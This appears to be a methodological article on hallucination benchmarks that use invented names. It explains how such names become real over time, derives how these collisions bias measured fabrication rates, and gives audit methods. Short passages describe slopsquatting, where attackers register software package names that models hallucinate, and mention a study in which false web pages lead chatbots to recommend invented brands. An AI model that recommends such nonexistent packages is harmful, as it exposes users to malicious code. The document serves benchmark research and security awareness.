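Whether a new thing distorts a score depends on the order of four dates:

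- the end of the reference data, such as the text collection in which the tester looks for the name
- the day of the check
- the model's training cutoff, after which nothing was added to its training text
- the day of the test

JetPrintIMIO is an invented printer brand in the test by Bang and colleagues. A tester might search for it in March 2025, both on the web and in a text collection that ends in December 2023. In June 2026, the tester might then ask a model with a training cutoff in January 2026 about the brand's printers.

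Suppose a company launches printers under that name in September 2025. By January 2026, reviews and shop listings may have entered the model's training text. If the model then describes the printers correctly, the scorer will count its accurate recall as a fabrication, because the test still labels the printers as invented.

If the company launches the printers in March 2026 instead, the model cannot have learned about them in training. Any details it gives are made up, so the scorer is right to count them, even though the brand now exists. Like the village shop, the printers are real but absent from the training text. A model that searches the web while answering is an exception, since it could find the company's website and describe the printers correctly.

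| Launch of the printers | Could the check find them? | Could the model know them from training? | Could it find them online during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Only on the web | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | No | No | No |

For models without web access, a simple precaution is to run the check after every tested model's training cutoff, so that anything that becomes real later is too new for the models to have learned about. But stated cutoffs are not always exact. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2024) found in *FRESHLLMS* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to some information from after their cutoffs, so it is safest to check just before the test.

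*PHANTOMBENCH* has a longer gap between the data used to check its names and the models tested. Jung and Gonen searched for the names in Dolma, which ends in 2023, but tested models as recent as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some of the 104 names that Gemini flagged using Google Search may belong to things that got their names after 2023, but the paper does not separate these from older things that are missing from Dolma.

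### How invented things become real

Some names are easy to predict. A tester in 2023 could have used the iPhone 17 as a nonexistent product, but Apple released it in 2025. Britain passed the Data (Use and Access) Act the same year, and a tester could easily have made up that title earlier.

Vu and colleagues planned for such changes in FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers they update. Some of the questions have false premises, such as "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" Musk was not married when they wrote it, but they note that the question would become valid if he married again. Other false-premise questions ask when the game League of Legends 2 came out and when element 120 was first synthesised. Those premises would become true if a developer released the game or physicists made the element.

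Premises can also become false. Until January 2025, it made sense to ask by how many seats Democrats controlled the US Senate. FreshQA then listed the question as having a false premise, because Republicans had taken control.

A new law can also make an answer key wrong. *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about common misconceptions, gives the answer that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Bang and colleagues point out that Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the test came out and later reversed the decision. The answer was wrong for a time, and a tester who checked it only before and after that period would not have noticed.

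A name that a language model invents can also come into use. When models write code, they sometimes tell the user to install a software package that does not exist. Anyone can register an unused name in a public package index, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting.

In 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported a harmless trial of the idea. Models had repeatedly recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli. A command with that name existed, but it came with a different package. Lanyado registered an empty package as huggingface-cli, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had included the mistaken installation command in the instructions for one of its public projects.

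A package becomes real once someone registers it, even if it is empty. Names that models suggest are especially risky to use in a test, because an attacker can ask the same models and get the same names.

Agloe, in New York State, became real because it was on a map. In the 1930s, Otto G. Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the mapmaker General Drafting made the name from their initials and placed it at a dirt-road junction in the Catskill Mountains. No such place existed, so its appearance on a rival's map would suggest copying. In the 1950s, someone opened a shop at the junction and called it the Agloe General Store, using the name on the map. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, General Drafting suspected copying, but Rand McNally could point to the shop.

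The shop has since closed, but Agloe is still unsuitable for a test because a model can truthfully describe both the mapmakers' trap and the shop.

### More web pages, but still no disease

Some invented things gain web pages without becoming real. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time and eye rubbing. Futurism reports that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, and that within weeks chatbots were describing the disease as real.

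The fakes were fairly obvious. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the team also made up the authors, their affiliations and a funder called the "University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad". Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot still called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. The disease now has a Wikipedia page, and peer-reviewed papers have cited the fake studies.

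A search for bixonimania now returns many results, but the disease still does not exist. A shop or a software package becomes real when someone opens or registers it under the invented name. A disease has to occur in patients, so publishing papers about it does not make it real.

Bixonimania is therefore not a collision, but a tester should still drop it. A model could correctly explain the hoax, much as it could explain that Sherlock Holmes is fictional. It could also repeat the fake studies' claims, which would be false, but Bang and colleagues would not call that a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. Neither answer shows how the model treats an unfamiliar name.

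When an invented name starts to appear in search results, the tester has to read them to find out whether the thing exists, because some results can be wrong, such as false entries in paper indexes.

### How losses build up

Let *r* be the fraction of the remaining invented items that becomes real each year. After one year, a fraction 1 − *r* is still invented, and after *t* years the fraction is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. The share that has become real is therefore

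$$L(t) = 1-(1-r)^t$$

There seems to be no published estimate of *r* for invented names, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Years since the check | Now real if *r* = 0.5% | Now real if *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 40.1% |

In a test of 2,000 invented names, about 50 would become real within five years at the lower rate and about 450 at the higher rate.

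The true rate must depend heavily on the kind of name. In the earlier café example, owners pick at random from 20,000 names. If 100 cafés open in a city each year, the chance that at least one takes a particular name is about 0.5%. If 5,000 open across the country, it is about 22%. Adding a city to the question therefore also keeps the item valid for longer.

The Catalogue of Life grows by about 2.2% a year, which gives a rough estimate of how often an invented species name becomes real. If every genus grows at that rate, one with 1,000 species gains about 22 a year. The chance that one of those new species receives a particular epithet already shared by 500 species is about 0.5% a year. In a genus of ten species, the chance for the same epithet is about 0.005% a year.

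The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to become real each year. If half the items can never become real and the other half do so at 10% a year, the average rate is 5% in the first year, but only about 33% are real after ten years, rather than the 40% the formula gives for a constant 5%. The average rate falls over time because the items that can become real gradually do, so a growing share of those left never will.

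For a model that does not search the web, *t* is the time from the check to the training cutoff, so two models that take the same test on the same day can face different numbers of collisions. At *r* = 5%, up to 5.0% of the items could have become real and entered the training data of a model with a cutoff one year after the check, compared with 14.3% for a model with a cutoff three years after it. An old list tends to put newer models at a disadvantage, although their training data will not include every new thing.

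Outdated answer keys cause a similar problem in ordinary question sets. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the answer keys of five sets with facts they found online in July 2025. For questions whose answers can change, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers were out of date. One key still named China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

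Across the five sets and eight models, between 8% and 24% of the replies to these questions matched the current facts but not the answer key. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share on four of the five sets. The figures are approximate because the automated search for current facts was about 90% accurate.

These results suggest that a test's age is a poor guide to how outdated it is. *BoolQ* and *Natural Questions* came out two months apart in 2019, but 64% of the answers in the first were out of date, compared with 24% in the second. The results do not give a value for *r*, because Jiang and colleagues chose questions with changeable answers rather than invented names.

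A tester can estimate *r* by checking the same list again after a year. If 12 of 2,000 names have become real, the estimate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.0%. For each match, the tester should find out when the real entity came into existence, because the first search may have missed it.

### Dating, rechecking and retiring items

The easiest remedy is to date each label, for example "nothing found by 1 March 2025". The invented item may still become real later, but anyone who reuses it can compare the date with a model's training cutoff to see whether the label needs another check.

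Vu and colleagues also record when they expect to review each question. One FreshQA question asks when the film *Metropolis* entered the public domain in Germany, and its review date is 1 January 2047, when the copyright will have expired. Invented names rarely have such a clear date, so testers have to recheck them at regular intervals or before each use.

Rechecking takes continual work. Vu and colleagues promised weekly updates to FreshQA. A copy of the project's page at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists 54 versions over about 62 weeks, from February 2024 to May 2025. The longest gap was nearly seven weeks. A test of invented names probably needs fewer updates, but it may have thousands of items to recheck.

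When a recheck finds a real thing, the tester should retire the item for every model. Rechecking only the names that a model described in detail, which are the ones that count against it, would make its fabrication rate look too low, because this would remove the real things it described and keep those on which it abstained.

A past date in the question can prevent this problem. FreshQA includes a question about which month of 2023 the PlayStation 6 was released in, and a later release would not make that premise true. The risk is greater with future dates. Jung and Gonen's rules for filling in numbers allow years up to 2299, so an invented election could become real if the town holds one in the stated year.

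### Making new names or impossible items

A tester can generate new names for each evaluation, as Bang and colleagues do, instead of maintaining an old list. This resets *t* to zero, but the tester still needs to check the new names.

Their results suggest that new lists can be reasonably comparable. They made three sets of 650 names, and the ranking of the models stayed consistent across them. They also replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the three models that produced the names, and the order of the three models they compared did not change. But these trials all used models from the same period, and newer models might invent names that are harder or easier to recognise as made up.

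Testers can also write items that are impossible by construction. Isaac Newton died 152 years before Albert Einstein was born, so no later event can make a meeting between them real. Testers need only reliable dates for both people, not a web search.

Items about an invented meeting between two famous people measure something different, because a model can reject the meeting using facts it knows about them. A model that rejects these meetings reliably might still make up details about an unfamiliar bookstore. It might also have learned to reject any surprising meeting, so the test should include real ones, such as Einstein's with the poet Rabindranath Tagore in 1930.

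A test needs valid questions for comparison, because false-premise questions alone can't reveal a drop in accuracy on valid ones. When Vu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 search results and told it to check whether each question had a valid premise, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 59.7% on false-premise questions but fell from 62.5% to 27.1% on valid ones.

Some invented items have unfamiliar names and will never become real, such as a paper at a 2021 conference whose proceedings are complete, or a senator from the 1950s. Where a complete list exists, such items seem the best choice for a test that people will use for years. This does not work for cafés, most products or anything else without a complete historical record.

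### What rechecking does to older scores

Retiring items can change a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a test has 1,000 names, of which 100 are especially attractive. A model fabricates 40% of the time on the attractive names and 20% on the others, so its overall rate is 22.0%. Companies then adopt 50 of the attractive names, and the tester retires them. If the model fabricates at the same rates on the remaining names, its overall rate falls to 21.1%, because the test has become easier.

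Retiring items whose names have become real would plausibly make the test easier, because companies want natural-sounding names and models fabricate more often about those. Replacing the retired items with equally plausible new ones would keep the difficulty about the same, but the old and new scores would still come from different lists.

For a fair comparison, the tester should score both models on the items that are still invented. This is easy if the tester saved the old model's reply to every item, but a published average is not enough. Without those replies, the tester has to rerun the old model, which may no longer be available. *TruthfulQA* originally used a fine-tuned GPT-3 model to judge answers, and Bang and colleagues report that researchers can no longer get the base model.

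If all the names are new, the old and new lists share no items to compare. The tester can instead run at least one older model on the new list and see how much its score changes. If a model's true fabrication rate is 20%, its scores on two random lists of 650 names will differ by more than about 4.3 percentage points by chance only one time in 20. A larger change would suggest that the new list is harder or easier.

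## How missed real items change the measured fabrication rate

Even a careful tester will probably leave a few real items in a test. How much they distort the measured fabrication rate depends on how many there are and how differently the model responds to real and invented items.

### The formula for the error

Suppose a test asks one question about each of *N* items, and a share *c* of the items are collisions. Let *f* be the true fabrication rate, meaning the share of truly invented items that get a substantive answer. Let *a* be the share of collisions that get one. The model then gives (1 − *c*)*Nf* substantive answers about invented items and *cNa* about real ones. The scorer counts them all as fabrications, so the measured rate is

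$$M = (1-c)f + ca$$

Subtracting the true rate gives the error:

$$M - f = c(a-f)$$

Missed real items cause no error in the measured fabrication rate if the model responds to them just as it does to invented items, as it would with a village shop that isn't in its training data. The error is largest when the model rarely fabricates but answers nearly every question about real things.

The table shows four models on a test with *c* = 4.6%, the share of names that Gemini flagged as real when Jung and Gonen gave it web access.

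| Model | True rate (*f*) | Answers on real items (*a*) | Measured rate (*M*) | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 60% | 4.7% | +2.7 |
| Careless | 80% | 90% | 80.5% | +0.5 |
| Careful and better informed | 2% | 70% | 5.1% | +3.1 |
| Less careful and poorly informed | 4% | 15% | 4.5% | +0.5 |

The careful model's measured rate is more than double its true rate. In a test of 2,000 names, 92 would be real, and the model would answer about 55 of those and 38 of the 1,908 invented ones. The usual 95% confidence interval for its rate would run from about 3.8% to 5.7% and miss the true value of 2%, because it accounts only for random sampling error. The same 92 names would barely change the careless model's measured rate.

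The last two rows are more troubling, because the ranking is wrong. The better-informed model fabricates half as often as the poorly informed one but gets a worse score, only because it knows more about the real things in the test. In general, if model 1 has the lower true rate, it still gets the higher measured rate when

$$a_1-a_2 > \frac{1-c}{c}\,(f_2-f_1)$$

With *c* = 4.6%, the fraction is about 21, so a model whose true fabrication rate is one percentage point lower than another's loses that lead in the measured rate if it answers 21 points more of the questions about real items. With *c* = 1%, it would have to answer 99 points more, which is hardly possible. To distinguish models one point apart, a tester therefore needs a collision share of about 1% or less.

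A model that knew everything and never made anything up would have *f* = 0 and *a* = 100%, so its measured rate would equal the collision share, *c*. A model that refused every question would have a measured rate of zero. Once the best models' measured rates are close to *c*, developers can lower them further only by making the models decline questions they could have answered correctly.

### When collisions lower the rate

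The error is negative when *a* is smaller than *f*, because the model then answers questions about the real items less often than questions about the invented ones. If *f* is 80% and *a* is 50%, the measured rate is 78.6%, which is 1.4 points too low. The error is never lower than −*cf*, so it can reduce the measured rate only very slightly when the true rate is low.

This can happen even when a model recognises the real thing. A model asked when a real concept was discovered may reply that it has no particular date. Jung and Gonen count such a reply as an abstention, although it assumes that the concept exists. They found that these replies made up a larger share of abstentions for common real names than for invented ones. A model may also ask which of several real things the user means.

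Bang and colleagues report that the Gemma models they tested refused to give information about medicines, whether or not the medicine existed. For such a model, *a* and *f* are both close to zero, so a real medicine included by mistake barely changes the measured fabrication rate.

### True and made-up answers about real things

A substantive answer about a collision may be correct or made up. Let *t* be the share of collisions the model describes correctly and *w* the share for which it invents details, so that *a* = *t* + *w*. If the tester wants to know how often the model made something up across the whole test, collisions included, the right figure is (1 − *c*)*f* + *cw*, and the measured rate exceeds it by only *ct*.

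For the careful model, *c* = 4.6% and *a* = 60%. If it described 50% of the real items correctly and invented details for another 10%, the scorer counted correct answers as fabrications, which added 2.3 percentage points to *M*. If it described only 10% correctly and invented details for another 50%, this error added about 0.5 points. In both cases *M* is 4.7% and the true rate on invented items is 2%, so the measured rate alone cannot show which happened.

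Another test by Bang and colleagues shows how much this split varies. They wrote 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, which the models had presumably seen in training, and recorded how often each model answered and how often it was right. The figures for wrong answers below include answers the judge could not verify.

| Model | Questions answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
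| Llama-3.1-405B | 43.2% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.2% | 17.3% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o and Mistral-7B answered about equally often, but GPT-4o was right three times as often. These rates also differ between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. A value of *a* measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate for another, even one from the same developer.

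Models may invent details more often about obscure real things than about things that do not exist. *HalluHard* (2026) compares questions about made-up artworks and papers with questions about real but little-known ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, using the same wording for both. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. The suggested reason is that a little-known work leaves enough traces in the training text to prompt a model to guess. If so, *a* can be well above *f* even when the model has learned almost nothing true about the real items.

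Many answers mix truth and invention, such as an accurate description of a real shop with the wrong opening year. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two ways to mark such answers. A scorer checking for faithfulness to a reference rejects anything the reference does not support, even if it is true. A scorer checking for factual correctness rejects an answer only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific detail.

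An invented-entity test is an extreme case of the first method, because its reference is empty, so every claim about the item counts as unsupported. This works for invented items, but for a collision the tester needs the second method, under which the wrong opening year would put the answer in *w*. People can apply the second method fairly consistently. When two annotators independently marked the same 300 answers for Valjakka and colleagues, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

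A model can also guess something true about a thing it has never encountered. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people and their work, uses invented researchers, founders and papers to measure how much a model can score by guessing. Its judge gives credit only for facts it can verify. Models scored at most 0.02 on invented people but about 0.06 on invented papers with descriptive titles, because the title lets a model guess the topic. A tester who estimates *t* for real papers should subtract the score that guessing alone would earn.

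### What happened when Jung and Gonen removed the suspect names

Jung and Gonen recalculated their results in three ways to see whether real items had distorted them. They did this for 64 fabrication rates, one for each combination of eight models, four question types and two sets of names (terms and named entities).

| Change to the data | Names or answers affected | Average change in points | Largest change in points |
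|---|---|---|---|
| Drop names that Gemini flagged or could not check | 254 of 2,260 names | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Drop names with a variant in Dolma | 156 of 2,260 names | 0.36 | 1.70 |
| Count close substitutions found in Dolma as abstentions | 327 answers | 0.45 | Not stated |

The first two rows show the size of the changes but not their direction. The third change can only lower a rate. Its average is as expected for 327 answers out of about 72,000 (eight models, four question types and 2,260 names). This average is an upper bound because many of the substituted names belonged to something different.

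These changes are small and partly due to chance, since removing any names from a test moves its rates a little. If Jung and Gonen had removed 254 names at random, rates like theirs would have moved by about 0.3 points on average, nearly as much as they did. Removing 156 random names would have moved them by about 0.2 points, so the names with variants seem to have had some effect beyond chance. A change of 1.70 points is also too large to be likely by chance.

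The error formula gives a rough estimate of *a* − *f* from the changes. If models responded to the 150 names Gemini could not check as they did to the rest, only the 104 flagged names made a difference. A change of 0.34 points then means that the share of questions models answered was about 7 points higher or lower for flagged names than for the others. The largest change would mean a gap of about 24 points. The careful model in the first example had a gap of 58 points, which would have moved its rate by 2.7 points, more than any change observed.

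The most likely explanation is that the flagged names were obscure. The Dolma search had found none of them, so OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, had no text to learn about them from. The models' abstention rates for rare real names also correlate strongly with their rates for invented ones. Some of the flagged names were probably invented after all, and for those there would be no difference.

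However, a correlation shows only that two rates rise and fall together. A model could answer ten percentage points more of the questions about rare real things than about invented ones in every setting, and the correlation would still be high. *HalluHard* found a difference of this kind, but it used papers and artworks that may have been better documented than names missing from Dolma.

Absence from Dolma, which ends in 2023, also doesn't guarantee that a name is obscure to a newer model. The eight models seem to be the ones Jung and Gonen used to compare invented and rare names, and the newest of those is Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model with a later training cutoff might recognise more of the 104 names.

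Jung and Gonen point out that every change was smaller than the margin of error (half the width of the 95% confidence interval) of the rate it altered. That is reassuring for these two small sets, but it would be a poor test for a larger list, because adding questions shrinks the margin of error without reducing the error from collisions. For a rate of 50%, the margin is about 3 points with 1,060 terms and about 0.5 points with all 36,901 terms in the full benchmark. In a big test, the error from collisions can easily exceed the margin of error.

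### Why low rates need more care

When models fabricate most of the time, collisions can change the measured fabrication rate only slightly. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 openly downloadable models for code, including code that uses software packages and features that do not exist. On those requests, the smallest models fabricated 88% of the time and the largest 61%. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be met, so *a* must be close to 100%. Even so, a collision share of 4.6% would raise the measured rate by only about 0.6 points for the smallest models and 1.8 points for the largest.

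When the measured fabrication rate is low, a few real names can account for much of it. The lowest rate that Bang and colleagues reported in 2025 for invented businesses, events and brands was 2.28%, or about 44 of 1,950 names, for Llama-3.1-405B. If 1% of the names (about 20) had been real, and the model had answered questions about 15 of them, about a third of its supposed fabrications would have concerned real things.

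Some more recent rates are just as low, but only for some kinds of question. In the tests by Jung and Gonen, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 2.42% of invented terms when asked whether they existed. When asked when a term originated, Qwen 3 14B gave a substantive answer 1.79% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 0.94%. The last figure represents ten answers about 1,060 terms, so it would halve if five of the ten terms answered were real.

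Collisions have little effect on a low fabrication rate if the model gets it by declining nearly everything, because it would also decline most questions about the collisions. Llama 3.1 8B often abstained on real things too, leaving 83% of the questions in the Wikipedia test unanswered. Collisions matter most for the models that are best at telling real things from invented ones. Llama-3.1-405B is more affected than the 8B model because it answered 43% of the Wikipedia questions but only 2.28% of those about invented businesses, events and brands.

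### Correcting the measured rate

If a tester knows *c* and *a*, the formula for *M* can be solved for the true rate:

$$f = \frac{M-ca}{1-c}$$

For the careful model, this gives (4.7% − 4.6% × 60%) / 95.4% = 2.0%. Each model needs a separate correction because *a* varies so much between them.

The next table applies it to Bang and colleagues' results for invented businesses, events and brands. The table assumes a collision share of 4.6% and uses the share of Wikipedia questions that each model answered as a stand-in for *a*. Both assumptions are for illustration only. Nobody has measured the collision share of this test, and real things that a web search misses are likely to be much more obscure than the subject of a Wikipedia page.

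| Model | Measured rate (*M*) | Assumed *a* | Corrected rate (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.28% | 43.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.58% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 18.74% | 95.9% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.98% | 92.2% | 77.3% |

Under these assumptions, collisions would account for nearly all of the 405B model's measured fabrication rate and less than 1% of Mistral-7B's, but the ranking stays the same.

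A corrected rate below zero means an assumption is wrong. With *M* at 2.28% and *c* at 4.6%, *a* cannot exceed about 50%, because a higher value would imply more substantive answers than the model gave.

The tester can estimate *a* better by adding known real items to the test, such as the obscure real names used to measure the search's miss rate. The estimate should come from the items the search misses, since only those resemble the collisions. The model's answers about these items also show how much of *a* comes from true answers and how much from made-up ones.

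If a tester has no estimate of *a*, it must still lie between 0 and 100%. Putting those two values into the formula gives bounds on the true rate:

$$\frac{M-c}{1-c} \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{M}{1-c}$$

If the lower bound is negative, it becomes zero. With *c* = 4.6%, a measured rate of 4.7% could mean a true rate between 0.1% and 4.9%, and a measured rate of 80.5% could mean one between 79.6% and 84.4%. Both ranges are 4.8 points wide, but only the first leaves the reader unsure whether the model has a problem. When *c* is uncertain, the tester should use its highest plausible value in both bounds, so that the range also covers the lower plausible values.

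### Checking the answered items by hand

A missed real item raises the measured rate only when the model answers, so a tester with limited time should start with the names that got substantive answers. A model with a low rate gives few such answers. Checking the 405B model's roughly 44 answers at ten minutes each would take about seven hours, compared with 325 hours for all 1,950 names.

In the example with 2,000 names, the careful model gave 93 substantive answers, 55 of them about real things. If the tester finds and removes those 55, 38 fabrications remain among 1,945 names, a rate of 1.95%. This is slightly below the true rate of 2% because the test still includes 37 real names on which the model abstained, and those abstentions count in the model's favour.

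When several models take the test, the tester should check every name that at least one model answered questions about, and remove the real ones from every model's results. That leaves unchecked only the names on which every model abstained, and any real names among these can only make the measured rates slightly too low.

The models' answers can help the tester find real items that the first search missed. If an answer places an invented café on a certain street, the tester can look for cafés on that street. The same unusual detail in several models' answers is a stronger hint that the café exists, since fabricated details often differ between models. But models trained on similar text can produce the same wrong answer, so the tester still needs a source outside the models.

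A name that nearly every model accepts is also worth checking again, because it may belong to something real, though it may just be a convincing invention. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, 16 of 17 models accepted an invented JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, which sounds like an ordinary tool for loading settings. The largest model added installation instructions and a security tip. The researchers report that the package is not in npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, so in this case one lookup is enough to check the name.

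### How many names to audit

Checking the names that models gave answers about corrects the scores but does not estimate *c*, because models may be more likely to answer questions about real things than about invented ones. To estimate *c*, the tester needs to check a random sample of the finished test more thoroughly than the original search did.

Suppose that the tester checks *n* random names and finds no collision. If a share *c* of the names were real, the chance of this result would be (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The highest value of *c* that is still reasonably compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

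$$(1-c)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *c*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *c* is small, ln(1 − *c*) is close to −*c*, so

$$c \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table also gives the working time at ten minutes a name.

| Random names checked, none real | Collision share is below | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
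| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 167 hours |

Collisions can raise a measured rate by at most the upper limit on *c*, in percentage points. A sample of 100 names is therefore plenty for a model that fabricates 80% of the time, but it is too small to rule out a true rate of zero when the measured rate is 2%. To keep the possible error below half a point, a tester needs about 600 names.

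The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every real thing in the sample. With a miss rate of *m*, the limit rises to about 3 / [*n*(1 − *m*)]. If an audit of 300 names misses 30% of real things, it can show only that *c* is below about 1.4%. The auditor should therefore use sources that the original search did not cover, such as telephone directories, registers or people who know the area.

The sample must also be random, and the limit applies only to the list as a whole. The benchmark by Jung and Gonen has 62,411 items, of which 300 are natural disasters. A random sample of 300 items would contain one or two disasters on average, far too few to show whether that category is free of real ones. A tester who publishes results for each category needs a separate sample from each.

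If the audit finds collisions, the rule of three no longer applies, and the tester can use an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. Three real names among 300 give an estimated collision rate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.9% by Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) gives a limit of this kind for a related error. It tests whether false web pages lead chatbots to recommend invented brands, and counts a reply as a success if it contains the start of an invented brand name. It also measures how often this happens by accident, using cases in which the model has seen no false page. The accidental rate was 0.30% in 1,680 cases without any evidence (upper limit 0.69%) and zero in 275 cases with genuine pages (upper limit 1.38%).

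The rule of three would put the second limit at 1.09%. Wilson's interval is wider because it leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end, whereas the rule of three leaves all 5% at the upper end. Either is acceptable if the tester names the method. The accidental matches came from ordinary phrases rather than real brands. One of the invented beginnings is also Chinese for "and cloud".

### What to state about the checks

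Readers can judge a fabrication rate only if they know how the tester looked for real items. At a minimum, they need a list of the sources checked for each kind of name. Besides their checks on drugs and diseases, Dies and colleagues report checking city and country names with GeoNames and targeted web searches, and other made-up words against several English word lists.

The coverage and accuracy of each source matter too. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of synthetic people, reports that a comparison with Wikidata, a public database of facts, flagged 342 matches. The comparison looked for the same name together with the same birth year or birth city. It covered 683,897 people with known birth dates and pages on at least five Wikimedia sites, so it would miss most private people. It used a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an entry it contains but sometimes reports a match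 by mistake. The target was one mistake in 10,000 lookups, so the number of lookups would show how many of the 342 flags to expect from error alone.

Counts also let readers notice inconsistencies. İlter re-examined the survey of phantom references after a reader asked how its headline rate related to its breakdown of failures, and the rate fell from 17.0% to 0.14%. For the new version, İlter archived the code, the saved search results, and the verdict on each reference with the basis for it. Testers can do the same for invented names, but later models may train on the published names. Testers can avoid this by releasing the list only when they retire it, or by sharing it with other researchers on request.

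For an invented-entity test, a full account would include:

- the meaning of "does not exist" that the tester used, and the place, date or kind of thing that each question specifies
- the sources searched, with the queries, settings and dates
- the number of candidates, how many each check rejected, and how many searches failed
- the policy on near matches
- the size of the random audit, how the auditors chose and checked the names, and how many turned out to be real
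- each model's rate before and after the removal of real items, with the number of answers behind it
- the assumed or measured value of *a*, or the bounds that follow from leaving it open

A tester might report that they searched the web for 2,400 candidate names on 1 March 2026, rejected 380 based on the results and dropped another 20 because the search failed. Two people then checked a random 300 of the remaining 2,000 in business registers and local directories and found no real ones. If their check missed nothing, the collision share is below about 1.0%. A measured fabrication rate of 4.0% would then mean a true rate between about 3.0% and 4.0%, however the model responded to any real names still in the test.
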